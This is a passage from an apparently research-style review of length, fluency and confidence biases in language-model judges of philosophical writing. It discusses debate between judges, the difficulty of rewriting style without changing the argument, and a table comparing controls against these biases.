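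Judges should probably not debate each other. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lengthened one answer in each pair and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3's verdict stayed the same 74.6% of the time when it judged alone and 68.7% after one round of debate with a copy of itself. Part of the drop may be instability rather than length bias, because the researchers encouraged the critic to disagree and the measure counts changes both toward and away from the lengthened answer. When a model instead read several independent verdicts and then gave its own, its consistency was usually close to that of a single judge.

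### Whether style and content can come apart

Most of these controls assume that rewriting can change a text's style, or that a judge can ignore it, without affecting the argument. This assumption may not hold in philosophy. Replacing "supervenes on" with "depends on" may look like a change of style, but it alters the claim. In some works, the form is also part of the argument. Plato's *Laches* ends without a definition of courage, and readers learn why courage is hard to define by watching each attempt fail. A list of premises would leave out much of what they learn this way.

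Researchers in other fields also have trouble changing one attribute of a text while keeping the rest fixed. *CoLD* (2025), which studies length bias in grading mathematical reasoning, points out that measuring the bias exactly would require a reasoning step with its meaning removed and its length unchanged, which nobody can observe. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) says it is intractable to produce ideal rewrites that change only one attribute, and uses approximations written by language models.

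An evaluator can accept all this and still measure bias, because it is often enough to separate wording from argument approximately. Suppose experts' scores for two versions of an essay differ by 0.05, while the judge's scores differ by 0.30 in the same direction. Even if the rewriting slightly changed the argument, about 0.25 of the judge's difference has no basis in anything the experts noticed. If a change of wording alters the claim, the experts' scores should differ more, and the evaluator can discard the pair.

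This reply doesn't help with works like the *Laches*, where nearly every rewrite would change the argument, though most chatbot answers are probably much easier to rewrite. It also fails if the experts favor the same style as the judge.

### Controls against the three biases

In this table, "measures" means that a control estimates a bias without removing it.

| Control | Length | Fluency | Confidence | Tested on philosophical text? |
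|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Yes | No | No | Only on short moral judgments, together with other changes |
| Rewriting in one style | If the rewriter aims for a fixed length | Yes | Yes, but the rewriter may raise certainty | Yes; rewording critiques hardly changed one judge's ratings |
| Premises and conclusions | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Altered pairs | Measures | Measures | Measures | For wording only, with the same reworded critiques |
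| RATE | Measures | Measures | Measures | No |
| Warning against verbosity | Yes, effect unknown | No | No | No |
| Separate scores | Partly | Partly | Partly | In use, but without a comparison to a single score |
| Reference answers or known replies | Partly | Partly | Partly; judges may still penalise hedges | Only as an answer key for well-known moral arguments |
| Judges from different developers | Where their biases differ | Where their biases differ | Where their biases differ | No |
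| Reasons before verdicts | No; often increased it | Reduced the preference for formatting in some judges | Unknown | For accuracy only, with mixed results |
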